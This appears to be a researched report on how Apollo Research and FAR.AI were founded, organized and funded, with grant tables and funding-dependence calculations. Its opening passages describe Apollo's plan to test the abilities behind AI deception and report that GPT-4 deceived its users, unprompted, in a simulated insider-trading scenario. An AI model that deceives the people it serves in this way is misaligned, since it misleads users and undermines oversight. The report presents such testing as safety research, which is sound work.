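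For the behavioural tests, they planned to divide deception into the abilities it requires and test each one separately. A model would need goals of its own, the ability to work out which steps serve them, and "situational awareness", meaning that it knows what it is and what situation it is in. A model could have one of these abilities without being able to deceive anyone, just as someone can have enough uranium for a bomb without knowing how to build one. Testing the abilities separately is therefore safer than trying to produce a fully deceptive model, and can give an earlier warning. But a model might have all of them and still not deceive anyone, so the founders did not rule out testing for deception directly under strict controls.

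Some people objected that this research was dangerous, because Apollo could create a deceptive model by accident or publish a blueprint for one. The founders called the concern plausible, but replied that the models of 2023 were too weak to cause the harm they feared, so what they could learn was worth the risk. They said they would reconsider as models improved. They also planned to limit what they published about interpretability, since a better understanding of how models work could help others build more powerful ones.

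A few months after the launch, Apollo Research advertised for three to seven more researchers and engineers. Balesni and Scheurer ran the behavioural work with advice from Hobbhahn, and Bushnaq and Braun ran the interpretability work with advice from Sharkey. Apollo had also recently formed a small policy team, with Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir as its full-time member, to support the technical work by helping to build an adequate system for auditing AI. In an early paper, the behavioural team put GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, under pressure in a simulated insider-trading scenario, and it deceived its users without being told to. The scenario was artificial, and one example cannot show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, but the result gave Apollo the sort of demonstration its founders had wanted to show lawmakers.

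### How Apollo differed from ARC Evals

In May 2023 the best-known group doing similar work was ARC Evals, a part of the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley that later became an independent organization called METR. ARC Evals was studying a wide range of dangerous abilities that models might have, such as copying themselves to other computers or acquiring money and other resources. Apollo intended to concentrate on deception and the abilities behind it, at least at first. Its founders described their approach as "narrow and deep" and that of ARC Evals as "broad and less deep".

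The two groups also used different methods. As far as Apollo's founders knew, ARC Evals was mainly testing behaviour and would turn to other methods later. Apollo would use interpretability and further training of models from the start, and would also do basic research on interpretability. The founders argued that without looking inside a model, nobody could make strong claims about whether it was planning to deceive.

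They added that a second team would be worth having even if it did the same work, because two groups are less likely to make the same mistakes. That is reasonable, but the groups were not entirely independent, since Barnes had supervised Hobbhahn's project at AI Safety Camp and both organizations came out of the same small research community.

### Nonprofit or company?

Apollo launched as a project of Rethink Priorities, a research charity with close ties to effective altruism. In the shorter announcement on its own website, Apollo Research (2023) told potential donors that it had American charitable status through this arrangement, though the status technically belonged to its sponsor. The founders planned to leave Rethink Priorities after 6 to 12 months.

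They had not decided what Apollo would become afterwards. In the forum post, they wrote that they were considering both an ordinary nonprofit and a "limited for-profit" form such as a public benefit corporation. They gave two conditions on which the choice would depend:

- how much money philanthropists were willing to give
- whether Apollo could find a product that people would pay for and that also made AI safer.

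The first condition mattered immediately because Apollo was $1.4 million short of what it needed for its first year. For the second, the founders suggested selling audits, red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) or interpretability tools.

They were openly uneasy about this. An auditor that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to please them, and the founders wrote that trying to maximize profits from such services "introduces obvious perverse incentives". They were unsure whether a for-profit company could fully serve the aim of reducing catastrophic risks. If they did start one, they would make sure it had no legal duty to maximize profit and would choose investors who shared their concerns about safety. Ideally, they wrote, all of Apollo's money would come from philanthropic or public sources.

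Three of the starting members had experience with an investor-funded safety company through Conjecture, which had raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists. One reader assumed that Apollo had chosen to be a nonprofit and asked why, given that audits could one day be very lucrative. The founders answered that they had not decided.

When Apollo became a public benefit corporation in 2026, it therefore took an option that its founders had described publicly from the start, though not the one they preferred. They had discussed a for-profit form only in the longer forum post, so people who read only the announcement on Apollo's website would not have known it was a possibility.

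### The two founding teams compared

FAR.AI's four research leaders had stronger academic records than most of Apollo's team. All four had finished a doctorate or were working on one, and Gleave and Perez had both spent time at DeepMind. At Apollo, Millidge and Bushnaq had doctorates and Hobbhahn was close to finishing his, but Scheurer had a master's degree, and Braun had only recently finished an undergraduate degree in computer science. Apollo's team had more experience at young organizations, especially Conjecture.

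They had also entered AI safety by different routes. Gleave and Emmons spent years at CHAI, and Open Philanthropy supported the doctorates of both Gleave and Perez. Hobbhahn, Bushnaq, Braun and Balesni went through programmes lasting a few months. Timing partly explains the difference. When Gleave started his doctorate in 2017, newcomers had few alternatives. By 2022, someone with a degree in physics or machine learning could try out the field without committing to another five years of study.

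FAR.AI began in Berkeley, where Gleave and Emmons were students and where many of the field's funders and researchers worked. London was a natural choice for Apollo because Sharkey, Braun and Millidge already had jobs there. Hobbhahn, a German, had moved to Britain to work on AI safety.

Apollo's founders agreed on a single research agenda before they started and divided the work between them, while FAR.AI's leaders had separate agendas and wanted a shared pool of engineers. Apollo also had an experienced manager at launch, whereas FAR.AI launched without an operations team.

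Gleave knew more about raising money than Hobbhahn and Bushnaq did, since he had helped award the Long-Term Future Fund's grants and they had only received them. Gleave left the fund in January 2022 and Hobbhahn's grant came that year, so Gleave probably had no part in awarding it.

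## The first grants to each organization, 2021 to 2023

Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn paid for most of the early work at both FAR.AI and Apollo. By the end of 2023, FAR.AI's largest known funder was Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and Apollo's was Open Philanthropy. Apollo also had several smaller donors, some of whom it has not named.

### FAR.AI's first grants

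Open Philanthropy began by backing one researcher, Ethan Perez. The October 2021 grant was for his four engineers, and in 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $463,693 for projects that he would lead over 18 months. By December 2022 it was evidently backing the whole group. That month it gave FAR.AI $625,000 in general support, which FAR.AI could spend as it chose. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI* describes FAR.AI as an organization that incubates and accelerates research agendas, and does not mention Perez.

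Tallinn's first grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's. In the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended that he give $582,000 to the Language Model Safety Fund, the name under which Perez had received his first grant. The receiving charity was the Players Philanthropy Fund, FAR.AI's fiscal sponsor, so this was almost certainly the same organization. For the second half of the year, *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $524,000 for the Fund for Alignment Research. The receiving charity was now FAR AI, Inc., which had incorporated that October and could take the money directly.

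In the first half of 2023, Tallinn's support rose to nearly six times that amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $2,028,000 for FAR.AI and $1,063,000 for FAR.Labs, its shared office. The total of $3.09 million was more than FAR.AI's known grants from both funders in 2021 and 2022 combined. Only ARC Evals, the group Apollo compared itself to, received more in that round.

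Open Philanthropy gave much smaller sums in 2023, including $460,000 in general support and $280,000 for FAR.Labs. It also contributed $49,500 to FAR.AI's Inverse Scaling Prize contest. The FTX Future Fund had agreed to provide the prize money, so Open Philanthropy may have contributed because FTX went bankrupt.

Another grant, of $645,750, paid the research expenses of independent researchers whom Perez would mentor. Open Philanthropy probably made it in late 2023, since a later grant for the same purpose has "2024" in its title. Perez was at Anthropic by then, but a funder could still use FAR.AI to pay people to work with him.

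### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

SFF calls its method the "S-Process", short for "simulation process". In each of the two rounds of 2023, six "recommenders" assessed the applications for Tallinn and a second funder, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. All of FAR.AI's and Apollo's money from these rounds came from Tallinn. The process works like this:

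1. Each recommender estimates how much good a further dollar would do at each applicant, depending on how much the applicant already has. The first $100,000 might pay for a vital hire and the tenth for something merely useful.
2. An algorithm hands out the money by letting the recommenders take turns. At each turn, it gives some money to the applicant where that recommender thinks it would do the most good.
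3. The recommenders discuss the result, voting on which topics to take first. They revise their estimates and the algorithm runs again, until the last meeting.
4. The funders make similar estimates about the recommenders, which determine how far they defer to each one.
5. The funders make their final adjustments and decide what to give.

A simplified example shows how the turns work. Suppose a funder has $400,000 to divide between a research lab and a summer school, and lets two recommenders, Ann and Ben, direct half each. They score the value of each successive $100,000 as follows:

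| Amount | Ann's score for the lab | Ann's score for the school | Ben's score for the lab | Ben's score for the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Second $100,000 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Third $100,000 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ann goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab, which she scores at 10, against 2 for the school. Ben scores the lab's second $100,000 at 2 and the school's first at 6, so he gives to the school. On her next turn, Ann gives the lab its second $100,000, which she scores at 8, against 1 for the school. Ben then gives the school its second $100,000, which he scores at 4, against 1 for the lab. The lab and the school end up with $200,000 each.

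If the funder had averaged the scores, the lab would have received $300,000 and the school $100,000, because Ann's low opinion of the school would have offset much of Ben's enthusiasm. SFF intends to avoid this, because it prefers grants that at least one recommender is excited about to grants that everyone mildly likes. The split also depends on how much the funder trusts each recommender. If Ann directed $300,000 and Ben only $100,000, the lab would again get $300,000.

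FAR.AI could therefore have received its $3.09 million with strong support from only one or two of the six recommenders, if Tallinn gave their views enough weight. Recommenders can publicly object to a grant, but none did in either 2023 round. Tallinn ultimately made the decision, because funders may depart from the recommendations or make grants that the process did not endorse.

### Speculation grants

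A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant round takes months, which is a long wait for a new organization with salaries to pay, so SFF offers "speculation grants" as advances on a possible later grant. According to the *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022), applicants could request one if they applied at least a week before the deadline. "Speculators" decided on the requests, and each could add at most $200,000 to a request they approved.

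The advance counts towards the final grant. In the first half of 2023, FAR.AI received advances of $170,000 for its general work and $380,000 for FAR.Labs. SFF deducted this $550,000 from the $3.09 million, leaving about $2.54 million to pay. If an advance is larger than the final recommendation, the applicant keeps the advance and gets nothing more. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, kept an advance of $315,000 although its final recommendation was $116,000.

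The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists a speculation grant to Apollo of $490,000 and a final recommendation of the same amount, so Apollo had already received the full sum as an advance before the round ended. If the limit of $200,000 per speculator still applied, at least three speculators must have approved the request.

Apollo and FAR.AI received more of Tallinn's money through two other channels in the second half of 2023. Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time as SFF's round. Its recommenders were different, but they too were advising Tallinn, its largest funder. It recommended $277,169 for Apollo and $472,577 for FAR.AI. SFF took these amounts into account when deciding its own, to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. Apollo also got $115,331 through Survival and Flourishing .Com.

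### Apollo's appeal on Manifund

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Apollo in June 2023, within weeks of the launch. Its grant notice, *Apollo Research*, records $1,535,480 for startup costs and lists AI governance, interpretability and the detection of deception among Apollo's planned subjects.

This and SFF's advance were enough to fund the existing team for about a year. In July 2023, Apollo sought about $600,000 on Manifund to hire three more engineers or scientists, each of whom would cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year. Manifund's "regrantors" award grants at their own discretion from budgets provided by a donor or the platform.

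Apollo Research declined to give a detailed list of its funders in its application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*. Austin Chen of Manifund then asked for at least a total. After checking with its biggest funders, Apollo disclosed about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 in speculation grants from SFF, and less than $200,000 from a few others. The Open Philanthropy and SFF figures match those funders' own records.

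Nearly all of the Manifund money came from two Anthropic employees, Tristan Hume, who gave $200,000, and Evan Hubinger, who gave $100,000. Apollo Research's Manifund account also shows gifts of $9,999 and $250, which brought the total to $310,249, about half of what Apollo had asked for. At its working estimate of $200,000 per person, Apollo could pay for about one and a half of the three posts for a year.

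Hume had met Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey and thought well of both. He noted that they had published work that contributed significantly to Anthropic's interpretability research. He also thought that people outside a large AI company could make useful progress on Apollo's subjects without much computing power, and that a London office could hire people who would have trouble getting an American visa. Hubinger wrote that his ideal agenda for a new alignment organization would be close to Apollo's. He was especially keen on combining tests for deception with interpretability.

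Hubinger had supervised Hobbhahn at MATS and properly declared this as a conflict of interest, but declaring it did not make his judgement independent. A mentor knows an applicant better than other donors do, but also has more reason to want him to succeed. Hubinger and Hume decided on their grants together, agreeing on a joint total of $300,000. Hume gave the larger share because he had a stronger preference than Hubinger for Apollo over the other projects he could fund.

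### Worries about growth, cost and access to models

Hubinger's first reservation was that Apollo might expand too quickly. Another commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, had the same worry but did not feel able to judge it. Apollo replied that growing too slowly was the greater risk in its case. It said that it had more experiments than its staff could run, that several of its members had worked together before, and that some had supervised others. It could also pause after one round of hiring, whereas if it decided to hire too late, it would have to wait about three months for a new colleague.

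This is a reasonable answer for three posts, but it is less convincing for the larger plans Apollo described in the same discussion. Apollo thought it could productively spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year and $10 million to $20 million in its second, and expected to have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it had the money. Growing from eight people to 30 within a year would make Apollo a very different organization to manage, and pausing hiring at that point would not reduce the payroll.

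Marcus Abramovitch was enthusiastic about Apollo but found it expensive per person compared with other projects on Manifund. Apollo pointed out that its $200,000 per person covered computing, pensions, insurance, travel and office space, which independent researchers often leave out of their applications. Its salaries were also well below those of its main competitors for staff. According to Apollo, a software engineer at Anthropic's London office earned £250,000 to £420,000, not including shares. Apollo wanted to raise its pay eventually but did not expect to match the AI companies.

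Abramovitch also wondered why SFF and Open Philanthropy had not fully funded Apollo. He guessed that they feared creating another organization that would speed up AI development, or wanted to save their money and let others contribute. In response to the first guess, Apollo said that it did not train models, so it would struggle to become such a company. It attributed the shortfall to several funders who liked Apollo so much that they assumed someone else had already filled the gap, or who gave less because they expected others to give more.

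This problem is likely when a few funders know each other and support the same groups. Each one saves money if another pays first, and the applicant has to spend time persuading them all. Abramovitch also saw a problem on the other side, because Apollo naturally wanted to raise as much as it could and nobody was in a good position to decide how much it should have.

Hubinger's second reservation was that a small outside group might struggle to get access to the most advanced models, which would slow its research considerably. He worried that people joining Apollo might have done more good at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, where access was easier, though an agreement between Apollo and the companies would largely solve the problem. Hume's view that the work was feasible outside a large company was a partial answer. Apollo's own replies covered growth and cost in detail but did not address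 access, even though its application listed testing major AI companies' models among its aims.

Apollo's founders wrote in May that they had not decided on a legal form. By July, the Manifund application described a plan to become a public benefit corporation within a year, which would help Apollo grow faster and draw on more kinds of funders. Apollo might take private investment if testing models proved profitable and donations fell short. Abramovitch said he would prefer a nonprofit to a company that sold audits, and thought donations in the first few years would be pivotal.

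### All disclosed grants through December 2023

The table gives the year or half-year where the month of a grant is unclear. Amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are recommendations, and SFF cautions that some grants may fall through for practical reasons. SFF's list of all its past grants shows lower totals than the table for the second half of 2023, with $643,000 for Apollo and $464,000 for FAR.AI, because it includes only the second of two instalments from Lightspeed Grants, while the table includes both.

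| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy | $425,800 | Perez's projects | Good Ventures |
| First half of 2022 | FAR.AI | Tallinn, through SFF | $582,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2022 | FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy | $463,693 | Perez's projects | Open Philanthropy |
| Second half of 2022 | FAR.AI | Tallinn, through SFF | $524,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
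| December 2022 | FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy | $625,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 or 2023 | FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy | $49,500 | Inverse Scaling Prize | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 or 2023 | FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 | Interpretability research with Alex Tamkin, an Open Philanthropy fellow | Open Philanthropy |
| First half of 2023 | FAR.AI | Tallinn, through SFF | $2,028,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
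| First half of 2023 | FAR.AI | Tallinn, through SFF | $1,063,000 | FAR.Labs | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2023 | FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy | $280,000 | FAR.Labs | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy | $460,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| June 2023 | Apollo | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 | Startup costs | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2023 | Apollo | Hume, through Manifund | $200,000 | New staff | Apollo Research |
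| July 2023 | Apollo | Hubinger, through Manifund | $100,000 | New staff | Apollo Research |
| 2023 | Apollo | Two other Manifund gifts | $10,249 | New staff | Apollo Research |
| Second half of 2023 | Apollo | Tallinn, through SFF | $490,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2023 | Apollo | Tallinn, through Survival and Flourishing .Com | $115,331 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
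| Second half of 2023 | Apollo | Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $277,169 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2023 | FAR.AI | Tallinn, through SFF | $404,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2023 | FAR.AI | Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $472,577 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2023 | "Gleave Alignment Summit" | Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $187,500 | Not stated | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
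| Late 2023 | FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy | $166,500 | Two-day alignment workshop | Good Ventures |
| Probably late 2023 | FAR.AI | Open Philanthropy | $645,750 | Researchers mentored by Perez | Open Philanthropy |

The totals below exclude the $645,750 grant, because its date is uncertain, and the $187,500 grant for the summit, because it is unclear whether FAR.AI received it. The summit may have been the workshop that Open Philanthropy supported, which took place before a large machine learning conference in December 2023. The totals also exclude $19,160 in later Manifund gifts to Apollo, which arrived around the end of 2023 or afterwards.

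### How much depended on two funders

According to Apollo's figures from July 2023, Open Philanthropy and SFF had provided about $2.0 million of its funding, and everyone else less than $0.2 million. The two large funders' share was therefore at least 91%. Adding about $0.31 million from Manifund lowers that minimum to about 80%.

Tallinn's further grants in the second half of the year raised the two funders' combined total to about $2.42 million. If the unnamed donors gave the full $0.2 million, Apollo had raised about $2.93 million, and the two funders had supplied 83% of it. If those donors gave almost nothing, the two funders' share was 89%.

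The Manifund money also has a link to Tallinn. In the first half of 2023, he gave $1,241,000 to Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, through Manifold for Charity, which also receives grants on behalf of Manifund. It is unclear who provided Hume's and Hubinger's budgets, so this does not show that Tallinn paid for their grants. If either large funder paid for those grants, the two funders' share of Apollo's income would be as high as 93%, even if the unnamed donors gave the maximum possible.

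FAR.AI's known grants through 2023 total about $7.59 million. Tallinn gave $5.07 million (67%) and Open Philanthropy gave the other $2.52 million (33%). Including the two grants left out above would raise the total to $8.43 million and lower Tallinn's share to 62%. Until the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy had given more than Tallinn. The large SFF round of early 2023 reversed this and supplied about 41% of FAR.AI's known income.

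Losing one funder would have hurt both organizations badly. FAR.AI would have lost two-thirds of its known income without Tallinn. Apollo would have lost about a third without Tallinn and more than half without Open Philanthropy. Apollo also raised money faster, though by 2023 funders had already seen several groups like FAR.AI get started. Apollo received about $2.7 million from named sources in its first seven months, while FAR.AI took more than a year from its first grant to raise a similar sum.

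The 100% figure for FAR.AI partly reflects which funders publish their grants. Open Philanthropy and SFF do, but many private donors do not. Other money was at least offered, since the FTX Future Fund promised some to the Inverse Scaling Prize. FAR.AI did not give an upper limit for its other gifts. Apollo did in July 2023, but its limit does not cover private gifts that arrived later that year. An extra $1.9 million from undisclosed donors would reduce the two funders' share to about 80% at FAR.AI and to about half at Apollo.

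## FAR.AI's growth and its wider set of funders, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Open Philanthropy overtook Jaan Tallinn as FAR.AI's largest funder by a wide margin, making six grants worth about $19 million in total. Support through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) fell to a small fraction of its 2023 level. FAR.AI also found several new funders and sold its expertise to AI companies and governments, but these sources seem to have brought in much less.

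### From lending engineers to four lines of work

FAR.AI had started by hiring engineers for other people's research. By 2024 it ran its own research, events, a coworking space and a grant programme, and it reported the cost of each in its Form 990, the annual return that American charities file with the tax authorities. Siviq, a site that republishes these returns, has the figures:

| Activity | Cost in 2024 | Share of spending |
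|---|---|---|
| Research | $2,956,925 | 34% |
| Workshops and other events | $1,957,949 | 23% |
| Grants to other researchers | $1,460,000 | 17% |
| Coworking space | $1,142,509 | 13% |
| Management and administration | $1,085,613 | 13% |

FAR.AI published 12 research papers in 2024. *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) lists among the highlights work on how much computing power it takes to attack a language model and on ways around the safeguards of OpenAI's models. Such experiments are expensive, and FAR.AI spent $1.93 million on information technology that year, presumably most of it on computing, which was nearly as much as the $2.01 million it spent on pay.

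FAR.Labs, FAR.AI's coworking space in Berkeley, had 40 to 50 members. It held weekly seminars and hosted new organizations temporarily as a "team in residence". Open Philanthropy gave $280,000 for FAR.Labs in 2023, and in 2024 it gave another $1.7 million over three years. Membership fees also help fund the space, and FAR.AI prices longer memberships to cover the running costs.

The Alignment Workshops bring together researchers, companies and policymakers. In 2024 FAR.AI held its largest workshops so far, in Vienna and the San Francisco Bay Area. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records $1.8 million over two years for FAR.Futures, its events and outreach programme. A year later the funder gave FAR.Futures $6.65 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*.

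The events and the office gave FAR.AI access to a second budget at Open Philanthropy, which pays for building up whole fields. The first covers work on AI risk. Different staff may have judged the applications, but most of the money in both budgets comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

FAR.AI had the equivalent of six full-time staff in July 2022, 12 full-time staff in December 2023 and 22 employees in 2024. The last figure is from its tax return, which counts everyone on the payroll during the year but not contractors, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. FAR.AI does not seem to have published a total for 2025. In January 2026 it had 15 researchers and planned to have more than 30 within a year.

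### Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024

FAR.AI could freely spend only about 11% of the money Open Philanthropy gave it from 2024. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists a grant of $2.16 million over three years, or $720,000 a year.

Two other grants, together worth $1.33 million, paid the research expenses of independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez, who was by then at Anthropic. Longterm Wiki dates the first, for $645,750, to January 2024. The amount of the second is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* gives $680,000, but a 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* mentions a 2024 grant of $2.4 million for the same purpose. These are probably the same grant, since Open Philanthropy changed the amount in September 2025. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a compilation of donors' tax filings, also shows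 a payment of $676,180 from Good Ventures in 2025, which is close to the lower figure.

On Perez's projects, FAR.AI works much as it did at the start, handling the money while someone else guides the research. It has evidently also become a fiscal sponsor, since one of its best-paid employees in 2024 had the title "fiscally sponsored project director". FAR.AI had left its own fiscal sponsor two years earlier.

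FAR.AI's largest grant of 2024 was for regranting. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* records $12 million in June for FAR.AI to give to technical AI safety research. This means that FAR.AI, which itself depends on Open Philanthropy, helps decide who else gets Open Philanthropy's money. In *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI explains that it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has little capacity to evaluate applications. One of these researchers is Nicholas Tomlin of UC Berkeley, who is using games such as chess and Go to look for ways to explain the decisions of superhuman AI systems. Nomination saves time, but it favours people whom established researchers already know.

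| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $645,750 | Projects mentored by Perez | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2,160,000 | General support over three years | Longterm Wiki |
| April 2024 | $1,800,000 | FAR.Futures over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $1,700,000 | FAR.Labs over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | $12,000,000 | Grants to other researchers | Longterm Wiki |
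| July 2024 | $680,000 | Projects mentored by Perez | Longterm Wiki |

SFF's grant for 2024 was about $383,000, according to Longterm Wiki. Tallinn had given FAR.AI almost $4 million the year before.

### Why revenue reached $24.3 million

FAR.AI reported revenue of $24.29 million for 2024, three times its 2023 revenue of $8.08 million. Contributions made up $23.25 million of the 2024 total, investment income $0.61 million and earned revenue $0.43 million. FAR.AI spent $8.60 million that year, which left a surplus of $15.69 million.

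The surplus is partly due to FAR.AI's use of accrual accounting, which counts a gift as revenue once the donor has firmly promised it, even if the money arrives later or is for later years. An unconditional grant of $3 million over three years would add $3 million to revenue in the first year and nothing in the next two. Revenue for 2024 could therefore include unpaid promises, money for future work and money meant for other people.

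Unpaid pledges explain little of it, since FAR.AI was waiting for $3.08 million at the end of 2024, or 13% of the year's revenue. Most of the rest had arrived, and FAR.AI's savings grew by $12.2 million.

If FAR.AI counted the whole $12 million for regranting in 2024, that grant was half of its revenue. It passed on only $1.46 million that year, all of it to Europe, so $10.54 million would have been left over. Funds that donors had restricted to a particular purpose or period rose by $13.37 million in 2024, and the leftover regranting money would account for 79% of that. The later years of the 2024 grants for FAR.Labs, FAR.Futures and general support, about $3.5 million in all, could account for the other $2.8 million.

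Without the $12 million, revenue was $12.29 million, up 52% on 2023 rather than the 201% shown by the reported figures. FAR.AI may also never have received some of the revenue it reported. If it recorded the second grant for Perez's projects at $2.4 million, the later cut to $680,000 would have removed $1.72 million of that revenue.

FAR.AI grew quickly. Its spending, excluding grants to others, rose from $2.76 million in 2023 to $7.14 million in 2024. It ended 2024 with $7.66 million in unrestricted funds, enough to cover about a year of spending at that level.

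### The donors in the tax filings

The public version of FAR.AI's tax return omits its donors' names, but American foundations and charities list the grants they make in their own returns. Grantable used these to count $31.5 million in payments to FAR.AI by 14 grantmakers between 2022 and 2025. Two of the 14, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, provided 81% of the money. Both manage donor-advised funds for other people, so their filings don't show who chose to give it.

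Some of the payments match grants from the original two funders in amount. In 2022, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation sent $625,000, the same amount as Open Philanthropy's general support grant that December. Founders Pledge sent $524,000, the same amount SFF recommended for the second half of that year.

The largest payment, $14.42 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, is listed under 2025, but much of it probably reached FAR.AI in 2024. A donor's tax year can start in the middle of the calendar year, and the payments listed under 2024 total only $8.2 million, far too little to explain the contributions FAR.AI received or the growth in its savings. The payment may well have included Open Philanthropy's $12 million for regranting, since no other payment on the list reaches $7 million, but this is a guess.

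A few foundations gave FAR.AI their own money. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2024, and the John and Daria Barry Foundation gave $100,000 in 2025. Together, these two grants make up a little over 1% of the funding Grantable counts.

The filings also show that the published grant lists left out some of FAR.AI's earlier income. FAR.AI reported $7.65 million in contributions for 2023, around $2.7 million more than its known grants from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn that year. The gap includes $400,100 that Manifold for Charity paid towards Perez's computing and other expenses. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn therefore probably provided less of FAR.AI's early funding than the 100% that their published grants suggest, although some of the $2.7 million may also have come from them.

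### The announcement of over $30 million

On 14 January 2026, FAR.AI announced that it had secured "over $30 million in funding commitments" during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters:

- Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy
- Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy
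- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University
- the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and several philanthropists pay for.

FAR.AI did not disclose how much each funder gave, but Coefficient Giving's grants are on record and account for nearly all of the money. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the funder's notice of a September 2025 grant of $28,675,000 over three years. Longterm Wiki is a secondary source, but there is little reason to doubt this figure. The notice mentions earlier support in April 2025, which fits Good Ventures' record of the $6.65 million for FAR.Futures, and the site's figures for several older grants match the funder's own.

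The April and September grants add up to $35.3 million, which is already more than $30 million. It is unclear whether FAR.AI counted both. SFF also recommended $919,000 in 2025, but only $200,000 of that was a plain grant. Survival and Flourishing Fund records list the other $719,000 as matching money, which a donor normally pays only if others give as well. Coefficient Giving's share depends on what FAR.AI included:

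| What FAR.AI counted | Coefficient Giving | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September grant only, with a total of $30 million | $28.7 million | $30.0 million | 96% |
| September grant only, with a total of $35 million | $28.7 million | $35.0 million | 82% |
| Both grants and SFF's $0.9 million, with nothing from the other three | $35.3 million | $36.2 million | 97% |
| Both grants, with a total of $40 million | $35.3 million | $40.0 million | 88% |

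The totals of $35 million and $40 million are high estimates, because an organization that had raised that much would probably have announced the higher number. If the total was $35 million, the other four funders gave $1.3 million between them. Subtracting SFF's full $919,000 would leave only about $0.4 million for Schmidt Sciences, CSET and the AI Safety Fund together.

FAR.AI more likely counted both Coefficient Giving grants, because together they cover all four areas in which it said it would use the money to expand. The September grant was for a larger research team, a new governance team, and fellowships and internships. The April grant was for events and other field-building, and FAR.AI planned to hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two.

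The other funders' budgets also make it unlikely that Coefficient Giving's share was much lower. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the EA Forum, puts Schmidt Sciences' giving in 2025 at $10 million across 27 grants, an average of about $370,000. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the whole AI Safety Fund at just over $10 million. Even if FAR.AI had received half of each sum, which is very unlikely, and all of SFF's matching money, Coefficient Giving would still have supplied about 76% of the total. CSET's undisclosed contribution would lower this share further, though probably not by much.

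FAR.AI described its funders as "a diverse group of leading organizations" and argued that diversified funding made it more resilient. It has more funders than in 2023, but it depends more heavily on its largest funder. Tallinn supplied 67% of its known grants through 2023, and Coefficient Giving supplied at least 82% of the 2025 commitments on any likely reading.

The length of the grants reduces the immediate danger. While both are running, they provide an average of $12.9 million a year, one and a half times what FAR.AI spent in 2024. The newer funders might also give more once they know FAR.AI better, but none of them could easily replace Coefficient Giving. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025, 40 times as much as Schmidt Sciences and 11 times as much as SFF.

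### Paid work for companies and governments

FAR.AI also earns money by testing AI models and advising the companies that build them. Under the consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*, no more than 10% of its annual revenue may come from for-profit AI developers. It charges them market rates where practical, to avoid subsidizing them. It may sign agreements that stop it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but not agreements that limit what it can say about publicly available ones.

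So far FAR.AI seems to be well below its limit. All of its earned revenue in 2024, which probably includes FAR.Labs membership fees, was less than 2% of its total revenue. However, the limit is looser than it sounds because it rises with every grant, including money FAR.AI will pass on to others. Ten percent of its 2024 revenue was $2.43 million, or 28% of what it spent that year. A limit that excluded money for regranting would protect its independence better.

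FAR.AI was working with governments on AI security by 2024, and it later won a contract from the European Union. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported that the office opened the tender in July 2025 for technical help in enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. One of the tender's six lots covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI won this lot as the leader of a group that includes SaferAI, which models risks from AI, and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats. SecureBio (2026) announced its part in the award on 3 February 2026.

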